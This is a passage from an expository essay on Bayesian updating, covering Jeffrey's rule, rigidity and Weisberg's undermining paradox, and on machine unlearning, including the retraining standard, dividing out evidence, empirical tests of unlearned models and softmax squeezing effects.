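The failure doesn't depend on these numbers. Let T be the claim that the light is tinted, and let the Eᵢ be the cells, here "red" and "not red". T starts out irrelevant to every cell, which means that P(T | Eᵢ) = P(T). Rigidity then gives

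P′(T | Eᵢ) = P(T | Eᵢ) = P(T)

Averaging over the cells gives the new probability of T:

P′(T) = Σᵢ P′(T | Eᵢ) · P′(Eᵢ) = P(T) · Σᵢ P′(Eᵢ) = P(T)

Therefore P′(T | Eᵢ) = P′(T). T is still irrelevant to every cell, so learning T can't change the probability that the bean is red. Ordinary conditioning has a more extreme version of the same problem, because the certainty it produces is permanent.

The proof also rules out cases where later evidence should strengthen a perceptual belief. In *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, Miller (2016) mentions a drug that makes colour vision unusually reliable. Someone who learns that she took it should become more confident in the colour she saw. But if she considered the drug irrelevant to the object's colour before she looked, a rigid update keeps it irrelevant, so learning that she took it cannot raise her confidence.

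### Weisberg's dilemma

A defender of Jeffrey's rule might keep the rule and let background beliefs determine its inputs. Weisberg's dilemma is about what happens then.

Suppose first that the look of the bean always multiplies the odds on "red" by four, as in Field's original proposal. She then ends at 0.80 whether she hears about the tinted light before or after looking, but she would also end there if she never heard about it.

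Holism implies that the multiplier should depend on what she believes. It might be four if she takes the light to be ordinary and one if she knows it is tinted. Someone who hears about the light first now ends at 0.50, which is right. But someone who looks first and hears about it afterwards ends at 0.80, because the proof above still applies to her. The two end up with different beliefs after the same experiences. The light was tinted all along, so it shouldn't matter when she finds out, whereas the order does carry information for the child who sees a scowl and then a laugh.

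On Weisberg's account, anyone who updates by Jeffrey's rule has to give up either holism or commutativity, and giving up commutativity still doesn't give the right answer when the defeater is learned after the evidence it defeats.

### A finer partition

The most common reply is that Weisberg chose the wrong partition. In *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, Wagner (2011) argues that rigidity clearly fails on Weisberg's partition, and that on an appropriate one later discoveries can undermine a belief in the way Weisberg demands. In *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean*, McGrew (2014) also rejects the assumption that everything is rigid on {red, not red}, and recommends updating particular beliefs instead of updating the whole distribution on one obvious partition.

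The reply works for the jelly bean. The partition has four cells, one for each combination of the bean's colour (red or not) and the light (tinted or ordinary). Both tinted cells have a weight of 1, "red in ordinary light" has a weight of 1.75, and "not red in ordinary light" has a weight of 0.25. Multiplying the original probabilities by these weights gives the sensible update in the table. The same weights give a probability of 0.50 for red if she hears about the light first. So fixed weights on a finer partition avoid both halves of the dilemma, at least for this defeater.

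Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, goes further and argues that the original story is incoherent. In his version, Sophia looks at a sock and her probability that it is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Using Jeffrey's rule on {red, not red} assumes that this was the only direct effect of the experience. Huber infers that Sophia has no new opinion about what caused the change. For all she believes, it could have been vision, testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality. She therefore has no reason to reconsider when she hears that the light makes all socks look red. If she had instead conditioned on "the sock looks red", she would presumably also have become more confident that the light was peculiar, since that would explain the look. Huber concludes that the puzzle may restrict when people can apply Jeffrey's rule but doesn't show that the rule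 is invalid.

Jeffrey took a similar view. Miller reports that he regarded rigidity as a precondition for using the rule, not as a feature of it.

Yablo objects to defences of this kind, though he is discussing ordinary conditioning. He calls evidence "inert" if learning it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the ways it could be true. He argues that restricting conditioning to inert evidence guarantees correct results only trivially, since any rule is correct if it is restricted to the cases where it works. And to check whether evidence is inert, we must already know the right new probabilities.

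The objection has some force against Huber, but it is too strong. A causal diagram can show that a partition is too coarse before anyone has worked out the right probabilities. Here both the colour of the bean and the light affect how the bean looks, so {red, not red} doesn't screen off the look from the light. But a diagram contains only the variables somebody thought to include.

### Can anyone list the defeaters?

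Each additional yes-or-no defeater doubles the number of cells. Ten defeaters and the colour of the bean make 2,048 cells, and twenty make about two million. Knowing how an experience affects each claim separately also doesn't determine the cells' probabilities. In Miller's example, someone sees a ball and becomes 70% confident that it is red and 90% confident that it is spherical. The probability that it is both could be anything from 60% to 70%.

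Unforeseen defeaters are a more serious problem than the number of cells. Miller imagines a colleague who may have slipped a hallucinogenic drug into his coffee. Suppose the person looking at the jelly bean has allowed for tinted light but not for drugs, and the probability that she has been drugged is 0.01 in each of the four cells. By the same proof as before, the drug remains irrelevant to all four, so learning that she took it leaves her 80% confident that the bean is red.

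Conditioning on how things appear doesn't end the regress. In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, Gallow considers someone who conditions on "the cube appears red" instead of "the cube is red", so that learning the lighting is strange doesn't undermine her evidence. But she might then learn that a neuroscientist has given her a drug that makes her an unreliable judge of how colours appear to her, even though the drug was irrelevant to the appearance beforehand. Gallow doesn't try to refute the reply that nothing could undermine a belief about appearances, but that is a substantial claim for an updating rule to depend on.

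A catch-all cell is more useful than a longer list of defeaters. The person could ask whether the look of the bean depends on its colour at all, rather than whether the light is tinted, and give "no" a probability of 0.20. Tinted light, drugs and causes she has never considered would all count as "no". Learning of any of them would take her back to 0.50, as long as she recognised what it implied and it had no other bearing on the colour. The catch-all is too crude for partial defeaters, such as a light that makes colours harder to distinguish without hiding them completely, and for conditions that make red beans look green and green beans look red.

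So the partition reply answers the claim that Jeffrey's rule makes undermining impossible, but it does this by moving most of the reasoning into the inputs. Huber accepts that when an experience directly affects a potential defeater, Sophia must specify her new probabilities for all the finer cells before she can apply the rule. McGrew likewise says that the problem of where inputs come from becomes more pressing once we recognise how much background information matters.

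### Gallow's conditional evidence

Gallow proposes his own way to produce those inputs. He suggests that the evidence an experience provides can depend on whether certain conditions hold. For example, Sabeen sees a cube that looks red. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red. If it is trick lighting, which can make objects look any colour, she has no evidence about the cube.

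An observer starts out 90% confident that the lighting is normal and thinks the cube is equally likely to be red or green. When the cube looks red, she might naturally condition on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red". This rules out a green cube in normal light, which had a probability of 0.45, and rescaling the rest raises the probability of trick lighting from 0.10 to 0.18. That increase is mistaken, because the cube was no more likely to look red under trick lighting than under normal lighting.

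Gallow's rule updates separately within each hypothesis about the lighting and, in its simplest version, leaves the probabilities of the hypotheses unchanged. Sabeen's probability for a red cube becomes 0.90 + 0.05, or 0.95. If she then discovers the trick light, it returns to 0.50. A second version also allows the experience to change the probabilities of the hypotheses. Huber shows that both versions are Jeffrey's rule on a finer partition, whose cells combine the hypotheses with the evidence each would provide. The rival rule and the partition reply therefore give the same probabilities, but Gallow also explains where the new cell probabilities come from.

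### Konek's rule

Konek's method assigns a weight to every possibility instead of every cell. After an experience, a person estimates, for each possibility, the chance that she would have had that experience if it were true. She then reweights her old probabilities by these estimates. She makes the estimates after the experience, so she doesn't need to have anticipated or described it beforehand.

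For the jelly bean, suppose she estimates that any bean would look this way in tinted light, while in ordinary light a red bean always would and a bean of another colour would one time in sixteen. Her probability for "red" again becomes 0.80. It falls to 0.50 if she then learns that the light is tinted and rises to 0.94 if she learns that it is ordinary. The probability of tinted light rises from 0.20 to 0.32, because tinted light would explain the look. The odds of tinted to ordinary light stay fixed given "red", since a red bean would look this way in either light, but rise sixteenfold given "not red".

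Konek proves that his rule agrees with Jeffrey's only under two strong conditions. The first is that all possibilities in a cell get the same weight, so if the process that changed someone's mind was sensitive to a difference between two possibilities, the partition has to put them in different cells. The second is that the change in the odds between two cells matches the ratio of their weights, which means the person's immediate reaction must have been the right size.

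He illustrates a reaction of the wrong size with a histopathologist who examines tissue from a tumour. She starts with probabilities of 1/2 for islet cell carcinoma, 1/4 for ductal cell carcinoma and 1/4 for a benign tumour. After examining the tissue, she changes these to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. That would be appropriate if her experience were three times as likely with a benign tumour as with either cancer. But she may think on reflection that it was twice as likely with islet cell carcinoma as with ductal cell carcinoma, which gives weights in the ratio 2 : 1 : 3. Her probabilities should then be 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8. Jeffrey's rule would have accepted her original reaction without this correction.

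The estimates can also take earlier experiences into account. In another of Konek's examples, Aamilah tosses an old coin in the dark. The first toss looks vaguely like heads, which makes her 80% confident that it landed heads. The second looks vaguely like tails. She thinks two tosses with the same result would almost certainly have looked the same, so the difference suggests there is enough light to see by. Her confidence that the first toss landed heads rises to 94%, although she has not seen it again. Fixing the weight of the first glimpse would have prevented this increase.

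Konek's main argument for the rule concerns accuracy. He uses a strictly proper score to measure the accuracy of the whole sequence of probabilities that a person holds over time. If a sequence doesn't fit the rule, some sequence that does fit it has higher expected accuracy whatever the true chances are. No other sequence has this advantage over one that fits the rule.

This is a good reason to want one's beliefs to fit the rule, but it doesn't determine which estimates to use. Konek requires only that the estimates be consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs about chances. Someone who made the bad estimate that beans look the same under any light would still obey Konek's rule, but she would use equal weights for tinted and ordinary light, get the same result as Jeffrey's rule on {red, not red}, and be unable to undermine her belief later.

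### Yablo's non-rigid updating

Yablo, who acknowledges a debt to Konek, supports non-rigid updating with the two coins and with Stephan Krämer's example of an injured ankle. Before the examination, the patient assigns a probability of 0.50 each to a sprain and a break, and considers them independent. The doctor then says that the ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken".

Logically, this is equivalent to "sprained", so conditioning on it leaves the probability of a break at 0.50. Yablo thinks it should rise. The doctor's finding may have been a sprain alone or a sprain with a break. If k is the probability that it was only the sprain, the probability of a break is

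k × 1/2 + (1 − k) × 1 = 1 − k/2

If k is one half, that is 0.75. The probability stays at 0.50 only if there was no chance that the doctor had detected a break.

As in the coin example, an orthodox Bayesian can get the same answer by conditioning on more information, here that the doctor chose those words. To do this, the patient needs probabilities for what doctors say in various circumstances, whereas Yablo's rule requires her to judge what this doctor probably found.

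Even so, Yablo's rule keeps some conditional probabilities fixed. The 1/2 and the 1 in the formula are the old probabilities of a break given each possible finding. Konek's rule similarly gives the result a more opinionated person would reach by ordinary conditioning on the experience itself. Both philosophers reject rigidity for the claim someone learns, but keep it for a more detailed description of how she learned it.

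Some conditional probabilities have to stay fixed in any single update. If all of them could change at once, raising the probability of "red" to 0.80 would imply nothing about any claim other than "red" and its negation. The defensible form of holism is that any conditional probability could be revised in some later update. Choosing which ones to hold fixed in a given update requires judging what the experience, or the developer's reason for the update, bears on.

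### Updates that outlive their reasons

Suppose a developer reads on a town's website that a new mayor has taken office, and edits a language model to raise its probability that there is a new mayor from 10% to 90%. There is a 5% chance that hackers altered the website. Before the edit, the model treated hacking as irrelevant to who the mayor is. If the edit keeps all probabilities conditional on there being a new mayor, or on there not being one, fixed, hacking stays irrelevant. The model can later learn that hackers did alter the page and still be 90% confident that there is a new mayor, even though the page was the only reason for the edit.

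To respond correctly, the model would need a probability of 0.10 for the new mayor given that the website was hacked and about 0.94 given that it wasn't. The weighted average of these is also 0.90. An edit that specifies only a question and its new answer doesn't include this link. Asking the model about the mayor and the website separately won't reveal that the link is missing. One has to ask who the mayor is on the supposition that the website was hacked. The probes that Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad used for sentences of the form "Given x, P" are one way to measure this.

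The same applies when a developer lowers a probability. If a complaint leads the developer to lower a model's probability for a true claim, and the complaint turns out to be forged, a model with no link between the complaint and the claim will keep assigning the claim a low probability.

Developers can't write every possible defeater into an edit, but they can link the edit to one general claim, that its source is sound, as with the catch-all cell for the jelly bean and the journalist's reliability. They can also record the reason for the edit outside the model and reverse the edit if the reason fails. The record should include the factor by which the edit multiplied the claim's odds, as well as the old probability. Raising the mayor claim from 0.10 to 0.90 multiplied its odds by 81. Suppose an independent newspaper report then multiplies them by nine, raising the probability to 0.99, and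 developers later learn of the hack. Resetting the claim to 0.10 would discard the newspaper's evidence. Dividing the current odds by 81 gives a probability of 0.50, which the report alone would have justified.

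## The case for matching a model that never learned the content

Dividing the odds on the new mayor by 81 gives the odds the model would have reached without the edit. The retraining standard applies the same idea to training data. When a developer must remove some data, they ask what probabilities the same training procedure would have produced without it.

Training involves chance, for example in a network's starting weights, so the same data can produce many different models. Yoon and colleagues therefore define unlearning as exact when it produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining on the retain set would. Approximate unlearning allows these two distributions over models to differ, up to a stated tolerance. *A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Machine Unlearning via Information Risk Minimization* (Jose and Simeone, 2021) measures the difference by KL divergence.

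The standard is appealing because it replaces a rule about ratios with a counterfactual question: what would the model be like if it had never learned the content? The developer doesn't have to choose a partition or decide which conditional probabilities to trust.

The standard also covers effects that nobody thought to list. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems and later has to remove the solutions from what the model learned. The solutions may have made the model better at mathematics in general. A model that refuses to answer those problems but keeps the wider skill hasn't unlearned the data, unless a model retrained without the solutions would also have the skill.

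### Removing data and controlling answers

Yoon and colleagues distinguish unlearning from suppression, refusal training, fact editing, and obfuscation, which disturbs a model's internal activations so that its answers on a subject become unreliable. A developer may need any of these, but a policy has to define success. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Under the retraining standard, the developer names the training data to remove, and the model should answer as a model retrained without that data would.

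The aims also require different tests. Many evaluations measure how often a model still gives the removed answers, and treat a lower rate as better. But a retrained model may get some of those answers right from other information. A model that refuses every question then scores better than the retrained model while behaving less like it.

The standard doesn't help a developer who has no particular data in mind. A developer who wants a chatbot to stop giving instructions for weapons has to decide how much ordinary chemistry it may discuss, and no forget set determines the answer.

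### Dividing out the evidence

A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to hypotheses and predicts by averaging over them. Learning multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is how probable the hypothesis made the data, and then rescales. Forgetting reverses this. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, give the formula

P(θ | retained data) ∝ P(θ | all data) / P(forgotten data | θ)

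where θ is a hypothesis and ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose a learner starts with two equally probable hypotheses, H1 and H2. It then sees a datum with a likelihood of 0.8 under H1 and 0.2 under H2, which raises the probability of H1 to 0.8. H1 gives the outputs a, b and c probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while H2 gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The weighted average for a is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.52, and the same calculation gives 0.28 for b and 0.20 for c.

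To forget the datum, the learner divides 0.80 by 0.8 and 0.20 by 0.2. Both give one, so each hypothesis returns to 0.50. The table compares the resulting predictions with those of three other policies. The last column gives each policy's KL divergence from the retrained learner, in nats.

| Policy | a | b | c | Distance from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the learner alone | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
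| Delete a and renormalise | 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Lower a to 0.40 by Jeffrey's rule | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Divide out the datum | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 |

Forgetting the datum changes the ratio of b's probability to c's from 7:5 to 5:7, because the datum favoured H1 and H1 favours b. Deleting a and renormalising cannot produce this reversal, because it multiplies both probabilities by the same number. Jeffrey's rule on {a, not a} also keeps the ratio at 7:5, so even with the correct new probability of a, it would give b the probability c should have and c the probability b should have.

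Deleting output a also leaves the learner much further from the retrained one than doing nothing does. The forgotten item is a piece of evidence, and a is an output that the evidence supported. Without the evidence, a still has a probability of 0.40. If the law also forbids a, the developer should divide out the datum, then remove a and renormalise, which gives 0.42 for b and 0.58 for c.

The first row of the table shows a problem with approximate unlearning. The untouched learner's predictions diverge from the retrained learner's by only 0.06 nats, so a test with a tolerance of 0.1 nats would pass a learner that had forgotten nothing and still ranked b and c in the wrong order. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the divergence between two learners' predictions never exceeds the divergence between their distributions over hypotheses. Here the divergence over hypotheses is 0.19 nats, so a test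 on the hypotheses would be stricter, but nobody can read hypotheses and their probabilities off an ordinary neural network.

In this calculation, the conditional probabilities of the outputs given each hypothesis stay fixed. Dividing out the datum is Jeffrey's rule on the partition {H1, H2}, with the odds on H1 divided by four, which is Field's multiplier in reverse. So for a Bayesian learner, the retraining standard is compatible with fixed ratios, provided that the partition's cells are hypotheses about the world and not the outputs the developer wants to change.

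### Copies, order and strength

The formula assumes that the forgotten and retained data are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026), in *Coherent Information Deletion*, give a version without this assumption, which divides by the probability of the forgotten data given both the hypothesis and the retained data. The difference matters when the forgotten data are a copy of the retained data. If a website automatically reproduces an article, the copy will match the original whichever hypothesis is true. Deleting the copy while keeping the original should therefore leave the probabilities of the hypotheses unchanged, because the copy adds no information to the original.

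Montcho and colleagues also show that deleting two pieces of data in either order gives the same result as deleting them together. For learners that use a loss function (a score for how badly a model fits the data) instead of a likelihood, they assume that deletion trades off loss on the forgotten data against a penalty for changing the current beliefs. They also require that deleting data in steps give the same result as deleting it all at once. Within a broad family of divergences, only KL divergence meets this requirement. This is a second argument for minimising KL divergence, but here it measures the change in the distribution over hypotheses, and the table shows that the smallest change to the distribution over outputs can be the wrong one.

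Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms*, prove that one class of learners can forget training examples exactly. A Gibbs algorithm picks a model at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the model's average loss on the training data rises. To forget some examples, the developer finds the distribution over models that maximizes the expected loss on those examples minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original algorithm. With the right penalty, this distribution is identical to the one that retraining on the retained data would produce. The calculation needs only the forgotten examples and the original algorithm, because the original algorithm already reflects everything else.

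Gradient ascent also raises the loss on unwanted examples, and *SoK* criticised it for giving a model no guidance on what to output instead. In the Gibbs result, the penalty supplies that guidance, but its size has to be exactly right. If the forgotten examples are 1% of the data, the penalty must be 100 times the one used in the original training. Doubling it leaves the examples with half their old weight, while halving it gives them a negative weight as large as their original positive one, as if the learner had trained to get them wrong. Forgetting too much also distorts the ratios. In the example with two hypotheses, halving the penalty would mean dividing by the likelihoods twice, so H1 would fall to 0.20 and the ratio of b to c would be 11:25 instead of 5:7.

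These results are hard to apply to real networks. A developer usually has one trained network rather than a distribution over networks. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) also shows that when training has several stages, the effect of unlearning that uses only the forget set depends on the order of those stages.

Nguyen and colleagues analyse another problem with approximate Bayesian methods, which is that dividing by a very small likelihood magnifies any error in the learner's current probabilities. Suppose an approximation gives a probability of 0.001 to a hypothesis that should have almost none, and the forgotten datum had a likelihood of 0.001 under that hypothesis and 0.8 under the only other one. After the division, the bad hypothesis has a probability of about 0.44. One remedy they propose is to skip the division wherever the current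 probability is below a chosen threshold. This protects the learner from such errors but leaves some of the forgotten data's influence in place.

### Comparing unlearned models with retrained ones

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested the standard on language models small enough to retrain many times. They invented facts about made-up names, so none of the models could have been trained on them before, and trained each model on four facts to forget and four to retain. They built a reference by repeating the training without the four facts to forget. They used nine models from five families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and ran each with five random seeds, for a total of 45 cases.

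Because the model also had to retain some facts, a developer could not simply go back to the version saved before the extra training. That version had seen neither the facts to be forgotten nor the facts to be retained, and its loss on the retained facts was 6.6 nats, against 2.4 for the reference.

Yang and Yeung produced 820 unlearned candidates with several methods. Researchers usually judge such candidates by comparing their answers with the reference model's on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung also tested new phrasings of the same facts. On the new phrasings, candidates that the usual comparison rated adequate had a loss 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, which Yang and Yeung estimated from similar facts that no model had seen. A gap of that size makes an answer about 17 times as probable, so these candidates had retained the facts they were meant to forget.

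Methods that train on particular phrasings, including gradient ascent, were especially prone to this. Methods that change the weights more directly, for example by subtracting the change produced by learning the facts, worked better on new phrasings but damaged the retained facts more.

Retraining was itself noisy. When Yang and Yeung independently retrained the reference model, the 90th-percentile shift in its loss on individual facts had a median of 0.93 nats across five model families, with a range of 0.82 to 2.92. Each family's value rests on only three retrainings. The average shortfall of 2.82 nats is well above the typical shift, but in the noisiest family, two retrained reference models could differ by that much on a single fact.

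The noise probably depends on what the test measures. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares two training runs with the same recipe but different seeds. On text that the experimenters had not added to the training data, the difference in loss had a standard deviation of only 0.0075 nats per token. A few invented facts learned in a short burst of training are likely to be much less stable than general knowledge of a language. A developer who wants to compare a ratio such as ship to truck with that of a retrained model should therefore retrain several times and measure how much the ratio varies.

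Yang and Yeung also checked a certificate with fixed thresholds. To pass, a model had to show no significant trace of the forgotten facts, have a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the retained facts, and return almost exactly to the original model's behaviour after relearning the forgotten facts. The reference, the model that unlearning is supposed to imitate, passed all three tests in only 1 of 45 cases. The thresholds caused this low pass rate, since even the original model, which had learned the retained facts and forgotten nothing, failed the loss limit in 41 cases.

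When Yang and Yeung reset the thresholds to match the reference and its noise, 38 of the 820 candidates passed. But 29 of the 38 came from the noisiest family, where the allowed gap was widest. This standard accepts any result within the range that retraining produces, so it is easiest to meet where retraining results vary most.

In another experiment, Yang and Yeung took the original model and subtracted 10 from the scores of the forgotten answers' tokens before the model converted its scores into probabilities. This divides a token's odds by about 22,000 and leaves the ratios among all the other tokens unchanged. The model still had the knowledge, but in 12 of the 45 cases it passed every test that only involved querying it, because the penalty happened to bring the loss on the forgotten answers close to the reference's. As in the third row of the table, where a had the right probability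 and b and c did not, a test of the standard has to cover the other outputs too.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned image classifiers with a group of independently retrained ones on six measures of their internal representations. Most unlearning methods produced classifiers that fell outside the range of the retrained group, even when they almost never recognised the forgotten content. A further retrained classifier, included as a check, showed no clear discrepancy. The internal differences are a reason for concern if someone may train the model further, but less so if the developer cares only about its present answers.

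### When the retained data contain the same error

The main objection to the standard is that a retrained model learns whatever the retain set teaches, including mistakes. Suppose the learner with two hypotheses saw two false data from the same source, each with likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 under the two hypotheses, and the developer found only one. With both data, the ratio of b to c is 25:11. Retraining without the one the developer found gives 7:5, and removing both would give 5:7. The retrained learner still prefers b because the other false datum is in the retain set, so the error the developer was trying to remove persists.

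*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in image classifiers. In one experiment, the researchers added a small white patch to some training pictures and gave them all the same wrong label, so that the classifier would mislabel any picture with the patch. In another, they swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs. They then removed some of the manipulated pictures, as if a developer had identified only those, and retrained. Retraining did not remove the harm even when 80% of the manipulated pictures were identified. These pictures could be as little as 1% of the original training set.

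How much harm remains depends on what the errors have in common. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) compares random labelling mistakes with systematic ones. A random mistake left in the retain set affects only the model's answer for that picture. But from a few pictures with the white patch, the model can learn the rule "patch means this label" and apply it to pictures it has never seen. If the careless annotator who labelled both cars and trucks made only occasional slips, the retrained classifier would be mostly sound. If the annotator habitually labelled vans as trucks, the classifier would still learn that error after every car was removed.

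Selective synaptic dampening can correct such errors better than retraining. It weakens the parameters that matter most for the forget set. Goel and colleagues found that it removed the effect of the white patch when only 10% of the manipulated pictures had been identified. But it failed completely on the cats and dogs, and it lowered the classifier's accuracy on other pictures.

True content can survive in the same way. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes observed information, which appears in the training data, from latent information, which a model can derive from patterns in that data. Deleting a sentence that gives someone's age removes little if another gives their date of birth. Yang and Yeung ran into this problem with TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts for testing unlearning. The official retrained model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten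 answers, while the loss was about 8 on comparable questions about facts that no model had learned. The retrained model could evidently infer much of what it had never seen, so pushing an unlearned model's loss to 8 would have made it less like the retrained one.

Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data, not to make the model answer correctly or decline to answer. If the retained data support an answer, the model may legitimately give it. If removing the data leaves the model guessing, we should expect wrong guesses and check whether a model retrained without the data would guess in the same way. A developer who still wants the model to decline to answer, or to answer correctly, has a different goal and should choose a different standard.

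This is a good reply when a person withdraws permission to use their data, because they are entitled to have the data's influence removed whether or not other sources are accurate. It doesn't answer the objection when the data are removed because they are false, since the developer then does want the truth.

In that case, retraining also discards what the developer has found out. Suppose town records show that the woman in the journalist's article was never mayor. A model retrained without that article loses it as evidence that she was, but doesn't learn that the journalist made a mistake. It still gives the journalist a 0.80 probability of being reliable, when the records should lower this to 0.36, and it leaves the claim about the town hall at 0.78 instead of 0.52. Removing all the journalist's articles would overcorrect, since even an unreliable journalist's claims are right 30% of the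 time in this example. To correct the model, the developer has to keep the article and add the records that contradict it.

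## What happens to the remaining outputs when content is removed

The ratios a model ends up with depend on how the developer removes the content, and they may not be the ratios the developer should want. Blocking an output, training against it and retraining without it can each leave the probabilities of ship and truck in a different ratio.

### Luce's axiom and the two buses

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed his choice axiom in 1959. Under the axiom, adding or removing an option leaves the ratios between the other options' probabilities unchanged. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives an equivalent form, in which choosing from a large set is like first choosing a smaller set and then choosing an option within it. The probabilities for the smaller set are then conditional probabilities, so removing an option amounts to renormalising the probabilities of those that remain.

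A classifier's last step satisfies the axiom. The network computes a score for each label, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(j) = exp(z(j)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

where z(j) is the score of label j. The ratio between two labels is exp(z(i) − z(j)), which doesn't involve any other label's score. If a developer blocks "automobile" and leaves the other scores alone, ship and truck therefore stay at 3 to 2.

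People often don't choose as Luce's axiom predicts when options resemble each other. Blavatskyy (2023) describes an objection that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. Suppose commuters are equally likely to go by car or by blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. Half the commuters should still drive, while the other half split between the buses. Luce's axiom keeps the car and the blue bus equally likely, and because the two buses are also equally likely, each option gets one third, as Bierlaire shows in *Nested logit models*.

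Removing an option reverses the bus example. Suppose travellers choose the car, red bus and blue bus with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the company withdraws the red bus. Renormalising gives 2/3 for the car and 1/3 for the blue bus, which implies that most red bus passengers would switch to driving. They would take the blue bus instead, so the ratio of car to blue bus would change from 2:1 to 1:1.

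The lecture notes *Random Utility Models 2* include another of Debreu's examples, which illustrates the same point without buses. People are evenly split between a trip to Rome and a trip to Paris, and everyone prefers Paris plus a dollar to Paris alone. If 99% choose the extra dollar, allowing for occasional mistakes, then 99% should also choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome, because the odds multiply under Luce's axiom. But people remain about evenly split between Paris and Rome even with the extra dollar, because a dollar decides the choice only between trips that are otherwise the same.

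Treating the two buses as one cell and keeping its total probability at one half gives the right answer. Grouping automobile and truck as "road vehicles", which gave truck 0.94, uses the same method. The developer has to know which options are close substitutes before choosing the cells.

### Training against an output

Blocking a label leaves the network as it was. To change the network itself, the simplest method is gradient ascent on the unwanted output's loss, which lowers the logarithm of its probability in small steps. Let y be that output. From the softmax formula,

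log p(y) = z(y) − log Σₖ exp(z(k))

The derivative of this with respect to z(y) is 1 − p(y), and with respect to any other score z(j) it is −p(j). A step of size η that lowers log p(y) therefore does two things:

- it subtracts η · (1 − p(y)) from the score of y;
- it adds η · p(j) to the score of every other output j.

When an output y is removed, the remaining outputs that were already likely gain the most probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that raising the score of the most probable alternative enlarges the sum in the softmax formula the most, so it is the most efficient way to shrink p(y). The ratio between the probabilities of two remaining outputs i and j is multiplied by exp(η · (p(i) − p(j))), where η is the learning rate, so it stays the same only if i and j were equally likely. The formula does not take into account how similar an output is to y.

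In the classifier example, a first step of size 1 multiplies the ratio of ship to truck by only 1.02. But the effect compounds, because a larger lead for ship makes the next step more unequal. The table shows the result of many very small steps, assuming for simplicity that training can adjust each score separately.

| Automobile | Ship | Truck | Ratio of ship to truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
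| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 12 |

Renormalisation would have kept the last column at 1.5, and a classifier that had never seen a car would favour "truck". Training against "automobile" moves the outputs further from that classifier's answer than renormalisation would.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* assumes that the step affects the remaining tokens evenly and so keeps their ratios. This is nearly true while they are all improbable, but it fails once one of them has gained a substantial share of the probability. In the earlier example of the word and its synonym, suppose the remaining 0.10 is spread thinly over many other tokens. Lowering the word from 0.70 to 0.01 in small steps then raises the synonym from 0.20 to about 0.96, whereas renormalisation would raise it only to 0.66. The practical problem the paper raises, that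 the synonym takes over, is therefore more serious than its calculation suggests.

Lowering the probability itself instead of its logarithm doesn't help. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the formula for that case, in which every change is multiplied by p(y), so the probabilities follow the same path but move more slowly as y becomes rare.

### Squeezing

Training against one output can also lower others that nobody wanted to lower. Truck's probability in the table rises to 0.17 and then falls to 0.08. To see why, we need the effect of a small change in the scores on each probability, which *F-GRPO* (2026) gives as

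Δp(i) = p(i) · (Δz(i) − Σⱼ p(j) · Δz(j))

An output gains probability only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average increase. When one alternative is much more likely than the rest, its large score increase raises that average, so the less likely alternatives lose probability even though their scores have risen.

The effect is worst when the unwanted output was unlikely to begin with. Suppose the developer trains the original classifier against "truck", which has a probability of 0.04, instead of "automobile". For every 0.010 that "truck" loses in the first small step, "ship" loses about 0.006 and "automobile" gains 0.016.

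Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that such a step always lowers the probability of the unwanted output and raises that of the most likely alternative. They then looked for the effect in language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards a preferred answer and away from a rejected one. The answers came from an existing dataset, so the model gave many of them a low probability.

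Over eight passes through the data, the probabilities of all the tracked answers fell, including the preferred ones. To find where the probability had gone, the model's most likely next token was recorded at every position in each preferred answer. The log-probability of the resulting sequences rose from −113 to −63. The model wouldn't necessarily write these sequences as answers, but the rise shows that it had become much more confident in the tokens it already favoured.

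The same experiments show that similarity has some influence in a real network, contrary to the simplified formula. Rephrasings of the rejected answers lost probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred ones, although training included no rephrasings. Outputs share the network's weights, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of similar ones. For the classifier, this would mean that training against "automobile" lowers the probability of "truck" in particular.

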